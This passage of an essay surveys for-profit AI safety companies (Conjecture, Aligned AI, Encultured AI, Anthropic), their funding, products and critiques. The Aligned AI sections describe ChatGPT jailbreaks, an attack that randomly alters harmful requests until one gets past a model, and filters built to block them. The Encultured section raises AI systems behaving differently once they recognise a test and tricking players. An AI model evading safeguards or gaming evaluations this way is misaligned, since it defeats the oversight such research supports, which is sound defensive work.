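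Conjecture said little publicly about how it would solve these problems. Two LessWrong users collected questions about the plan in a post that LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists alongside the original proposal. By June 2023, commenters who had asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it had received no answers, and Conjecture was withholding details under its secrecy policy. Outsiders could not tell whether it had a method it considered too dangerous to publish or only a goal.

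Many of the company's interpretability researchers left because of the change of direction. The two people behind janus had already left in late 2022. Sharkey left in 2023 and co-founded Apollo Research, another London AI safety research group. By then, Leahy had himself turned against interpretability research, arguing in a March 2023 talk at MIT that it would probably do more harm than good by default.

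The founders had hoped to give researchers the security to develop an idea over several years, but the interpretability team had about one year. Founder control made it easier to drop the company's best-known line of work, because Leahy was the only director and needed nobody's agreement. Sharkey was working elsewhere by the time other laboratories showed what sparse autoencoders could do.

### Verbalize and the 2023 critique

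In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, an online transcription service, and sold it directly to individual users. The market was crowded. OpenAI had released its speech-recognition model Whisper for free in September 2022, and established companies such as Otter and Fireflies sold similar services.

The most detailed public criticism of Conjecture, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, appeared in June 2023. It had two anonymous authors, a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as Whisper, though they knew of no detailed test. They estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products, which would be about seven of its 22 employees.

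The critics doubted that Conjecture could satisfy both investors and alignment researchers. As far as they knew, many of the existing investors had little interest in alignment, so they expected the company to face pressure to find a way to make a profit before its next funding round.

They then argued that even a successful product could push Conjecture into the AI race. If the company built a popular product on its own models, which it had promised not to push beyond the best available, a competitor could copy the idea and run it on a stronger model rented from OpenAI. Customers would prefer the better version. Conjecture would then have to join the race by training models as strong as OpenAI's, or rent them from OpenAI and help pay for a rival's next model.

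The argument depends on how easily others can copy the product. The critics accepted that some products might be intricate enough to protect, or might work well with weaker models, but Verbalize did not seem to be one of them. A third option soon became more practical, when Meta released its Llama 2 models for commercial use in July 2023. A small company could build on a capable model without training it or paying a rival for access. Conjecture gained no advantage from this, because its competitors could use the same model.

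The critics suggested "springing governance" to guard against commercial pressure. The founders would keep their financial stake, but their voting shares would pass to an outside board if an agreed event occurred, such as the company reaching a certain value or signs that artificial general intelligence was near. This would have given Conjecture the outside check on its founders that it lacked. Conjecture's published reply did not take up the suggestion.

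Conjecture's leaders called the critique "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They complained that it attacked strategies they had already abandoned and drew on the confidential discussions of August 2022. The critics answered that more than 90% of it rested on public information and their own views, and they removed two details that might have come from those discussions. The company agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had published this judgement itself.

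Conjecture's leaders also thought the critics were worrying about the wrong companies. They believed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they wanted to and not because investors demanded it. They thought anyone who cared about the race should campaign for a ban. The critics thought Conjecture contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but did not think this exempted it from criticism.

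If ambition drives the race more than investors do, founders who do not want to race and who hold a majority of the votes can stay out of it. This partly answers the charge that taking investors' money would turn Conjecture into another OpenAI. It does not address the copying problem, because founders who refused both to train stronger models and to rent them would still lose their customers.

### Judging a laboratory by its early results

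The critics also thought that all of Conjecture's public research together would not meet the standard for an academic workshop paper, which is lower than for a main conference paper. They compared it unfavourably with the work of Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a similarly inexperienced staff.

A commenter on the critique objected that Conjecture was deliberately doing "hits-based" research, in which most projects fail and a rare success makes up for the rest. After the polytope project, the team had worked in sprints of about two weeks, written up what it found and moved on if the result was not promising. It labelled most of these write-ups preliminary. The commenter argued that holding them to an academic standard would push researchers towards small, safe projects and discourage them from sharing early findings.

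Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked how funders were supposed to choose between groups, since any group can describe itself as hits-based. He argued that a defender should be able to give specific reasons for expecting Conjecture to have a hit. The critics added that $10 million and a staff of twenty were towards the upper end of what they would want anyone to spend on speculation alone.

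Suppose, hypothetically, that a good team has a 10% chance of a hit with each project and a poor team has a 2% chance. Over ten independent projects, a good team would have a 35% chance of no hits (0.9^10) and a poor team an 82% chance (0.98^10). An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after ten failures, put the chance that the team is poor at about 70%. Early results could therefore reasonably affect a decision about millions of dollars, although about 30% of teams with that record would be good.

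The calculation also assumes that people can recognise a hit when it appears. The critics listed sparse autoencoders among Conjecture's outputs, but chose to assess the simulators essay, the polytope paper and the secrecy policy in detail because those had excited the company's leaders. The commenter had argued for the autoencoder work, and strong follow-up results arrived three to four months later. The commenter was largely right, though DeepMind was later disappointed with the method, and its eventual value remains open.

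The critics had also recommended that most people work at other safety organisations instead of Conjecture. The commenter at first thought this unjustified without inside knowledge. After Shah replied that people recommend employers on far less evidence, the commenter accepted that a warning was appropriate and objected only to its wording.

### ControlAI and the end of the company

Conjecture's leaders gave more attention to policy from 2023. They had at first dismissed the idea that AI developers and governments could coordinate, but had changed their minds by the end of 2022, partly because other safety groups had proved eager to cooperate. Leahy spoke to British policymakers and appeared often in the press. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that November he attended the first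 international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

Around the time of the summit, a campaign group called ControlAI grew out of this work under Andrea Miotti, who had led policy at Conjecture. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* lists Leahy as a co-founder from November 2023, while other accounts describe him only as an adviser before 2026. ControlAI is a nonprofit, and its *Superintelligent AI* calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Such a campaign has no product to sell, and few venture capitalists would expect a return from a law that would stop the business plans of the largest AI companies.

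Leahy and Alfour kept the company going alongside the campaign. In late 2024 they wrote *The Compendium* with Miotti, Scammell and Shimi, which argued at length that the race to build artificial general intelligence would end in disaster. That December, Leahy and Alfour published Conjecture's plans for 2025 and beyond, *Conjecture: A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They warned that AI on its current path would flood the world with poor-quality output and undermine computer security, and might well end in catastrophe. The subtitle included the phrases "software senescence", which suggests programs that decay as they age, and "cognitive provenance", which suggests tracing where a piece of reasoning came from. The company still wanted AI whose workings people could follow, but it now presented this as a better way to make software.

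In March 2026 Leahy announced in an essay, *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, that the project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI to run its work in the United States. ControlAI says in *Connor Leahy* that he now focuses on policy and has briefed governments including those of the US, the UK and Canada. The move was consistent with Conjecture's 2023 response to its critics, which said that people worried about the race should push for a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the first bill in the US Congress to propose one.

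Conjecture's critics in 2023 expected its products to struggle and the company to then train larger language models in search of better ones. Neither Verbalize nor cognitive software became the large business the founders had counted on, but Conjecture never joined the developers of the strongest models, so the more serious part of the prediction was wrong. The critics also expected the company to change direction again. This was more accurate, as the company moved on to cognitive software and its chief executive turned to campaigning.

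In 2022 Leahy correctly predicted that Conjecture could stay out of the race and that its founders would keep control. He was wrong about how easily a small company could make money from existing models. He also expected a shortage of talented people to limit Conjecture much more than a shortage of money. But in November 2022 the company said it was narrowing its research because of limited funding, and when hiring slowed in 2023, the critics believed this was mainly because it could not raise enough to expand.

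## Aligned AI: selling alignment methods to other companies

Stuart Armstrong announced Aligned AI, an Oxford startup, on 17 February 2022, seven weeks before Conjecture's launch. Aligned AI planned to sell its research itself, as methods that other companies could build into their own AI systems, whereas Conjecture planned to fund its research with whatever online services turned out to be popular.

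Armstrong had been a senior researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on AI safety and on how to spread between galaxies by taking apart the planet Mercury, as Filan (2022) notes in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. His co-founder and chief executive, Rebecca Gorman, grew up in Silicon Valley and had been starting small businesses since childhood. According to Lev-Ram (2023) in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, they met at a talk where Armstrong argued that an AI system will misjudge what people want if it relies on their behaviour alone.

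EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes the company as a benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* lists it as a private limited company incorporated on 13 December 2021. Britain has no legal form for benefit corporations, so the founders would have had to write any binding duty to that purpose into the company's rules. A reader of the announcement asked whether the company was a British or an American benefit corporation and how much money it had. Armstrong replied only that it was currently based in the UK.

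### Why alignment would need a supplier

While they were doing research together, Gorman sometimes asked Armstrong how alignment methods would get into real AI systems once somebody had invented them. He answered that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar labs would build them in, and she then asked about everybody else. In a public question session in March 2022, Gorman described Aligned AI as their answer to that question.

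The argument assumes that many organisations will run AI systems capable of serious harm and that most of them will have no alignment researchers. An organisation without such researchers can do little with a research paper and needs software it can buy and install. But a charity can supply software too, so this is a better reason to have a supplier than to make that supplier a business.

Gorman's other reason did depend on Aligned AI being a business. Some effective altruists take well-paid jobs so they can give much of the money away. She hoped a company could attract them by letting them earn well while working on alignment.

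Gorman said companies would buy the product even if no law required it, to avoid legal settlements and bad publicity, just as engineers buy design software so that their skyscrapers and bridges stay up. Aligned AI planned to start with research and later build the results into a product. The founders said they would sell a method only if they believed that doing so would not disproportionately boost AI capabilities.

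Aligned AI planned to begin with limited AI systems and spread alignment methods widely before anyone built AGI. One reader advised it to hire people who could sell and to offer a broader package that also dealt with bias and privacy, since companies were already paying for help with those. Another asked whether Aligned AI could align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and how much it would charge. Armstrong told this second reader to contact Gorman on LinkedIn.

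### Value extrapolation

The founders had staked the company on one idea, which they called value extrapolation and later concept extrapolation. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to make people happy and trains it on videos of happy people. In the training data, a happy person and a video of a happy person always occur together, so the system cannot learn from the data which one the developer cares about. Once the system can act in the world, it could make people happy without filming anyone, or it could produce endless footage of smiling faces without making anyone happier.

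The training data fits the second goal better, because the system saw only videos. Armstrong argued that a system would be safer if it considered that people might have meant the first goal, and then pursued both goals. To do that, it has to notice that its training data fits more than one goal and work out the alternatives. It could also ask a person which one to pursue.

The company believed that solving this problem was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment", as Armstrong wrote when he opened the March question session. Some readers thought this was too strong. One, who had followed his work for years, downvoted the announcement. That reader would have welcomed a plain plan to turn some good ideas into a business, but researchers had long disagreed about whether this approach could work, and the announcement did not explain what had changed.

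Armstrong gave two reasons for his confidence. He thought the problem was so central to alignment that one mistake would not make all the work on it useless, as could happen with other approaches. He and his colleagues had also already come up with several key concepts, which suggested more progress was possible. He did not point to a new result that might have persuaded someone who doubted the approach.

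Another reader saw little difference between value extrapolation and "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's older proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's proposal starts from an idealised person, while value extrapolation extends a concept from one setting to another and needs no theory of human psychology. This distinction is fair, because a program can detect that two features no longer occur together without any information about people, though somebody may still have to specify which feature matters.

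A third reader guessed that the company would train several models on the same data and ask a human for help when the models disagreed. The reader thought this was promising but worried that Aligned AI would "get distracted by the immediate deployment issues" and make less progress on problems specific to AGI.

### The CoinRun test

The company's best-known result, published in September 2023, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past pits and monsters to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), co-written by Lee Sharkey, later of Conjecture, had used the game to study how an agent, the program that plays the game, can keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the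 end of the level.

In the training levels of *CoinRun*, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" always earn the same reward, so training on those levels cannot separate the two goals. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to separate them after training with an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

Their agent first learned from levels with the coin on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. In one version of the experiment, the agent pursued the average of the two. If each goal is worth 1 point, reaching only one scores 0.5 and reaching both scores 1, so the agent scored highest by reaching both where it could.

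In the other version, a person would look at two pictures, one for each candidate goal, and choose the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, scored by the chosen goal. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places and compared them with a standard agent and a simple rule.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the simple rule (percentage points) |
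|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: keep moving right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The researchers described the best result as a more than fourfold improvement because 16.20 is over four times 3.63. The ACE agent got the coin in about a fifth more levels than the standard agent but still missed it in 28% of them. Its behaviour had changed in the right way, though. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get it.

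The comparison was not quite even, since the ACE agent practised on the new kind of level and the standard agent did not. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also describes a simpler remedy, which is to spread the coins over the right-hand fifth of the training levels. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere. But developers can do this only if they know in advance which features to separate. ACE is meant to find the ambiguity after training, which would be more useful in situations nobody had foreseen.

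CoinRun is an easy case for this method because it has only two plausible goals and a person can tell them apart at a glance. More candidates alone would add little difficulty, since ten yes-or-no answers can pick one goal out of 1,024. It is harder to ensure that the right goal is on the list and that a person can recognise it. A person can identify a coin from a picture, but might not see that one of two plans from a very capable system depended on deceiving somebody.

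Outsiders also could not check the method because ACE was proprietary. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* that a patent was pending. Gorman hoped to use ACE in robots, so that one trained to pick up a cup in a simulator could handle cups of other shapes in other rooms. Such a robot would be safer but also more capable. A company press release carried by Silicon Canals, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, promoted the result as progress towards AI that acts on its own. ACE probably did little to advance capabilities elsewhere, since the company kept the algorithm to itself and had tested it on a simple game.

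### Filtering requests to chatbots

Aligned AI also worked on chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users soon found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developer tried to block. Within days, Armstrong and Gorman proposed a filter in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (2022). A separate language model, told to play a suspicious safety engineer modelled on Yudkowsky, would screen each prompt before it reached the chatbot.

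The founders gave a 95% chance that somebody would break this exact version within a week, and readers soon did, with prompts aimed at the filter itself. They gave later variants a 70% chance of helping with the safety of AI below superhuman level and a 40% chance of helping with superintelligent AI.

In early 2025, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested a more careful version against an attack that makes thousands of random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling words and switching capitals, until one version gets through. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

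The filter asked a model several times whether a prompt was dangerous or looked like a jailbreak. Each "yes" counted as +2 and each "no" as −1, and a positive total blocked the prompt. With five answers, at least two had to be "yes" to block a prompt. The researchers tried the filter with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with a much smaller model from Meta. Both versions blocked all 1,045 altered prompts that had jailbroken leading chatbots in the original study, and at least 99.5% of the altered prompts in each of three other sets. Of 250 ordinary prompts, the smaller model blocked one, a question about meeting "hot girls", and the Claude version blocked none.

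The researchers estimated that the filter would make this attack about 500 times harder. They argued that an attacker could not easily adapt, because a prompt garbled enough to confuse the filter would probably confuse the chatbot too. That argument is good against random changes but weaker against someone who writes a clear prompt to fool the filter, as readers had done in 2022. None of the test sets contained such prompts.

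A filter like this protects against people who misuse a chatbot. It would do little to stop a capable system that pursued a harmful goal of its own, since that system could cause harm after an innocent request. Aligned AI released the code for free, which suited the aim of spreading safety methods but gave potential customers less reason to pay.

### AI chaperones

In August 2025 the company applied the same approach to unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Some users form a parasocial relationship with a chatbot, a one-sided bond like a fan's with a television presenter, and news reports had linked such attachments to several deaths. *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) proposed having a second model, the chaperone, read the conversation as it develops and step in when a bond begins to form.

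They had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten of them the user became attached to the chatbot, in ten the chatbot only flattered the user, and ten were ordinary. Another Claude model then judged each conversation five times after every message. When the chaperone needed all five judgements to agree, it stopped all ten attachment conversations and none of the others. Under a majority vote, it also stopped six of the ten flattering conversations. When one vote was enough, it stopped nine of those and three of the ordinary ones.

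Ten cases are too few for much confidence, since a chaperone that caught only 74% of attachments would still catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10). The conversations may also have been unusually easy, because Claude both wrote and judged them. Real attachments often grow gradually, but the chaperone caught these after about two messages on average. In one case it caught the attachment after the opening line, in which the user said they now trusted only the chatbot.

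Rath and colleagues acknowledged that they needed to test the chaperone with real users and other models. The chaperone used about ten times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process, as an ordinary chatbot, which would make it expensive to run. The experiment tested only detection, not whether interrupting or rewording a conversation would help the user. It also did not test whether a chaperone could detect manipulation by a system more capable than itself.

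### Investors and customers

Gorman told EnSpire Oxford, in *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, that she had funded the company through "bootstrapping and angel investments". Bootstrapping means using the founders' own money and any revenue, and angels are individuals who invest their own money in very young companies. She said no grants or awards from the field had helped. Some investors had made advances towards her after showing interest in investing, and she advised against working with such people.

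Aligned AI raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million in a round that closed in 2023, Kahn reported. It is the company's only round with a public figure, and neither the investors' names nor the total raised is public. If the valuation included the new money, the investors received about 3% of the shares. The round was less than a tenth of what Conjecture raised in 2022, and would have paid for about three engineers for one year.

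Gorman's ambitions went far beyond this budget. In August 2023 Lev-Ram described Gorman's team as building an alternative to OpenAI, and Gorman said the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle. But Aligned AI does not appear to have named a paying customer or published its revenue.

Aligned AI's products mostly addressed problems its customers already had. EquitAI, which dates from March 2023, made a language model's answers gender-neutral, and faAIr measured and ranked gender bias in different models. In September 2023, the two tools won a bias-reduction prize at CogX, a technology festival. The founders also presented *Measuring and removing bias in AI* to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum. According to London Futurists, in *Aligning AI before it's too late, with Rebecca Gorman*, Gorman had advised the EU, the OECD and the UK Parliament on AI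 regulation.

Gorman thought this still served the original aim. In a news article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, she expected methods that make chatbots less toxic to help prevent future AI systems from harming people in other ways. The link is plausible for ACE, which deals with a system's uncertainty about its goal, whether the system is playing a game or running a factory. It is much weaker for EquitAI, because a system can use gender-neutral language and still pursue the wrong goal. Any customers who paid probably did so mainly for help with bias and unreliable software. The reader who worried about distraction in 2022 was at least partly right, although the company kept publishing research.

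The large labs also became competitors in supplying other companies. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a model that other developers could run themselves to check chatbot conversations for unsafe content. Rath and colleagues named it as perhaps the closest earlier work to their chaperone. A small supplier can still do well by covering risks that the labs neglect, and Rath and colleagues argued that nobody had previously used an AI agent to detect parasocial relationships.

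Companies House listed Aligned AI as active in spring 2024, and the chaperone paper appears to be its latest published research. No sale, closure or larger funding round has been publicly reported since.

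## Encultured AI: from a video game to healthcare

In August 2022, Andrew Critch and Nick Hay announced that their company, Encultured AI, would make a video game. They planned to sell the game to the public as entertainment and also use it to test AI systems, whereas Aligned AI wanted to sell safety methods to businesses.

Critch, the chief executive, is a mathematician who had worked as a stock trader and then as an AI safety researcher, most recently at the University of California, Berkeley. By April 2022 he had cut his Berkeley work to about a day a week. He had also designed the method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a source of grants for AI safety, uses to divide its donors' money.

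The job board of Protocol Labs, a technology company, lists Encultured AI as founded in 2021 and based in Oakland, California. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* describes it as a public benefit corporation "working to make AI safer and healthier for human beings", which is broad enough to cover both a game and a medical service.

Conjecture's founders chose to start a company mainly to get a lot of money quickly. Critch (2024) wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that it took him most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to realise he should be working on businesses. He also liked the feedback a business gets from its customers. If a company grows only by helping people, its growth keeps it doing useful work, and it can pay for itself without donors.

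### Choosing a product

Before they had a product in mind, the founders wanted to build benchmarks, or standard tests, of whether an AI system can understand and assist people. The tests needed many participants. The founders first planned to pay them, then considered how to make the work pleasant enough that they would not have to pay much, and finally decided to offer a product people would want for its own sake.

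They compared six kinds of service. Besides looking for useful data, they asked whether the company could follow market incentives without drifting from its goals, and whether progress in the field would calm or worry rival powers such as the US and China.

| Service | Could grow safely by following the market? | Good source of data? | Stabilising between rival powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Possibly | Not great | Yes |
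| Social media | Possibly | Yes | Not especially |
| Education | Harder | Yes | Not especially |
| Therapy or coaching | Possibly | Difficult | Unclear |
| Healthcare | Yes | Difficult | Yes |
| Video games | Yes | Yes | Can be |

Education did badly on the market question because parents and governments pay for it while children and students use it. A company could sell more by pleasing the buyers without doing much for the users. Gamers mostly pay for their own entertainment and can stop when bored.

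The founders nearly chose healthcare first. They cared about it, and an AI system that helps patients has to deal with many of the problems they wanted to study. They set it aside because privacy laws made it hard to get data.

### One product for players and for tests

Players would pay for a game world they enjoyed, and researchers would put experimental AI systems into it. A system that ruined players' fun, by wrecking what they had built or changing the game's culture in ways they disliked, probably should not act on its own in the real world either. If the game became popular enough, the company would challenge leading AI labs to have their systems play it in a way people approved of.

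In *Announcing Encultured AI* (2022), Critch and Hay wrote that they expected the incentive to attract more players to be "highly aligned with our long-term goals". If they were right, product pressure would do little harm. Conjecture had planned separate product and research teams, but at Encultured, improving the game would also improve the test, because each AI system would meet more people, and more kinds of people.

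A reader asked how the company would compete while "optimizing for various things other than what players want". A rival studio could spend its whole budget on pleasing players. According to another comment, alignment testing might itself lead to what players want. This is plausible up to a point. A game is better with a computer-controlled companion that understands what the player is trying to do and helps without getting in the way, and building one means solving a small alignment problem.

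However, the founders' rules show where the two goals could conflict. If players demanded violence, Encultured might allow some, but only alongside features that rewarded people for avoiding it. It also promised to keep the game suitable for experiments however the product developed. A studio with no research aims would have neither restriction. The rule on violence might have hurt sales little, since successful games such as the farming simulator *Stardew Valley* contain little of it. Experiments are a bigger problem because researchers learn most from AI systems that might misbehave, and those systems are the most likely to drive away paying customers.

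Another reader pointed out that an AI system may behave differently in a game than in reality if it realises it is being tested. If the public played, nobody could keep the test secret from a capable system, which might also trick some of the players. A few experts could work under much tighter control, but they would produce too little data. Another commenter agreed and thought new models should enter the game only in high-security settings.

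This is a serious problem for the business plan, because a game earns more with more players, while a test of a dangerous model needs a small, controlled group. Encultured could have run a public game and a closed version for testing, but the closed version would have had few paying players, and the company would again have been using a product to fund research. The founders' claim is more plausible for weaker AI systems that cannot recognise a test, which included many systems in 2022.

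The plan also required the game to succeed first, because labs would have little reason to accept a challenge from a game nobody played. Conjecture could publish interpretability research while it looked for a product, but Encultured's main contribution to safety depended on success in a crowded entertainment market.

### Could the founders make a game?

Several readers thought the company would not get that far. One had belonged to small teams of beginners that tried to make games and failed within a month or two. This reader noticed that Encultured was not advertising for a game designer and had not said what players would do, and gave about an 80% chance that the difficulty would shock the founders and they would give up within a year.

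Someone replied that the company already had Brandon Reinhart, a professional game developer since 1998. He had worked on *Unreal Tournament* at Epic Games and spent 12 years at Valve, where he helped develop and lead the well-known online games *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. The sceptic had missed this but still could not tell what the game was about. A designer of partly cooperative games added that people from established genres often underestimate how much thought a new kind of game requires. Reinhart's experience was a good answer to the charge that nobody at Encultured knew how to build a game, but a weaker one to the doubt about the design, which the founders had not described.

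Readers also proposed cheaper ways to get players. Encultured could build AI characters for other studios in return for permission to run experiments, or add its AI to a popular game that is easy to modify, such as *Minecraft*. Either would have brought in players much sooner, but Encultured would have depended on another firm's permission, and most of the players' money would have gone to that firm.

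### The money, and what became of the game

The only public funding figure comes from *Encultured AI* (2023), an entry in VCBacked's startup database. It lists a total of $4.1 million, with the latest round, a Series A, in March 2023. The entry lists no investors and cites no announcement, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, Encultured raised less than half as much as Conjecture did in 2022 and more than five times Aligned AI's one known round. That would employ 16 people for a year at $250,000 each, which is a small budget for a large online game.

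It is unclear who funded Encultured. Critch has called Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and Long-Term Future Fund donor, a co-founder of the company, but without saying whether Tallinn invested. Protocol Labs lists Encultured in its network, but this does not show that it bought shares. There is also no public account of who holds the votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the founders could overrule their investors, as Conjecture's founders could.

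Encultured does not appear to have released a game. No public report describes an alignment test on its platform, either by its staff or by any AI lab. The company may have built prototypes or run private experiments, but other researchers have had no results to use.

About two years after the announcement, a reader noticed that the company had moved to healthcare and asked Critch for a post-mortem and whether another team should take up the idea, perhaps starting from Encultured's designs. The discussion under *Announcing Encultured AI* shows no reply. The sceptic was right that the founders would give up the game, though they may have taken longer than a year. They have not said whether they stopped because the game was hard to make. The reason could also have been money or a change in their priorities.

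### Why healthcare?

The company presented the pivot as the next step in a longer plan. It said it had started in gaming to learn how people and AI interact, and had always meant to apply the lessons well beyond entertainment. It had come to see healthcare as the likely next field. Its goal for 2027 and beyond was "artificial general healthcare", technology that could repair damage to cells, organs, people and perhaps groups of people.

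Critch gave a fuller argument in October 2024, estimating about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He saw a further 50% chance of extinction by a slower route, in which people keep control of AI at first but companies gradually automate mining, construction, manufacturing and freight until machines can maintain an economy without people. He thought some people would knowingly accept this because they cared more about their own goals or wanted AI to replace humanity. Making AI obedient would not help, he argued, since the systems could be obeying those people.

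His remedy was to strengthen industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries would lose their customers if humanity disappeared, so they have a commercial reason to lobby for rules that keep people alive and in charge.

By this argument, a company can make the world safer by prospering, without funding any research or running any tests. This aligns business and safety goals much more closely than the game did, but makes it very hard to tell whether the company is succeeding at safety, since almost any profitable healthcare firm would count as doing so. Healthcare is already one of the largest industries in rich countries and has plenty of lobbyists, so one more startup would add little unless many others followed. Critch hoped they would, and wrote that he would be content if only some of his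 bets succeeded.

One reader of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the LessWrong version of Critch's essay, asked in the comments how people could keep laws in their favour once they had lost economic, political and military power. Critch answered that people had to avoid losing it, and that they still had influence over healthcare as customers. His answer explains why he wanted to protect the industry but not how it would withstand much faster-growing ones. Another reader raised that objection, arguing that anything serving only humans would soon be tiny beside an economy of machines.

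Critch's list of industries worth protecting includes entertainment, so the argument does not explain why Encultured left games, either. He preferred healthcare partly because it improves and lengthens lives now, and partly because it raises practical alignment problems, such as how AI can care for people while respecting their right to make their own decisions. He also thought a country might see a rival's progress in entertainment as a threat, since entertainment could spread propaganda.

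### HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai

The company now trades as HealthcareAgents. Critch explained that a patient can hire it to gather their medical records in one place, research a health question and prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. Staff use AI tools, which they develop as they go. They do not train AI on sensitive patient data, and patients can have their data deleted afterwards.

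This partly avoids the privacy problem that put the founders off healthcare in 2022. Patients share their own records for their own benefit, and the company does not need to collect them for training. But the founders had originally wanted customers because customers would take part in experiments and produce data about what people value. The service Critch described could teach its staff about caring for people with AI, but other developers could not use it to test their systems.

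Critch still spent one to one and a half days a week on the problem of controlling AI, through his work at Berkeley and as a volunteer at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He therefore did the work closest to alignment research outside the company, which took most of his remaining time. By 2024 the fund was also giving grants to for-profit companies without taking shares in return, though the companies still had to satisfy the donors. Critch did not say whether Encultured had received such a grant.

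Encultured tried out several brands to see which would attract customers. Its *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* tells visitors they may have arrived through advertisements for BayesMed, CureWith, HealWith or other names. The form offers help for patients and support for clinicians, mostly in the United States.

A separate product, theMultiplicity.ai, has no particular link to medicine. A user types a question once and gets answers from several AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with a summary of where they agree and disagree. G2's software directory entry, *theMultiplicity.ai*, lists a starting price of $5 a month. Comparing answers can reveal a mistake that only one model makes, but models trained on similar text may all make the same one. The product also relies on the leading developers' models, so its success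 would presumably bring them some revenue. Conjecture's critics had warned of this in 2023, although the amounts from a small company would hardly affect the race.

Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, an April 2026 copy of Critch's personal website, lists Encultured AI, HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai together as his full-time job. Encultured AI has outlasted Conjecture but has not published its revenue or how many patients it has served.

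## Anthropic: the same form at far larger scale

The publicly known funding of Conjecture, Aligned AI and Encultured AI totals about $15 million. Anthropic raised more than eight times as much in its first round, in May 2021, and had raised about $141 billion by October 2026, so lack of money cannot explain what it did or failed to do. Anthropic also chose to train some of the most capable AI models in the world, which the other three avoided doing.

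### The first two rounds

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic in early 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before going public. Members of the team had helped build GPT-3 and studied how language models improve as they grow.

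Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on research that needs a lot of computing, to develop large AI systems that people can steer and understand.

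In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round, of $580 million. Tallinn invested again, alongside two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic wanted most of the money for computing and growth. It had about 40 employees at the time, and paying them $250,000 each would have cost $10 million a year.

Several of these investors also funded alignment research through grants. Tallinn had given to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Moskovitz's fortune funded Open Philanthropy. Unlike a grant, an investment may be returned with a profit, and the investor can then give that money away. This probably helps explain why people who already cared about AI safety put hundreds of millions of dollars into one new company while grants to individual researchers stayed small.

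FTX's collapse affected Anthropic much less than it affected the FTX Future Fund's grantees, because Anthropic already had Bankman-Fried's money. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers. Dario Amodei later said that the shares had carried no votes, so the bankruptcy did not give anyone new a say in running the company.

### Why safety research might need frontier models

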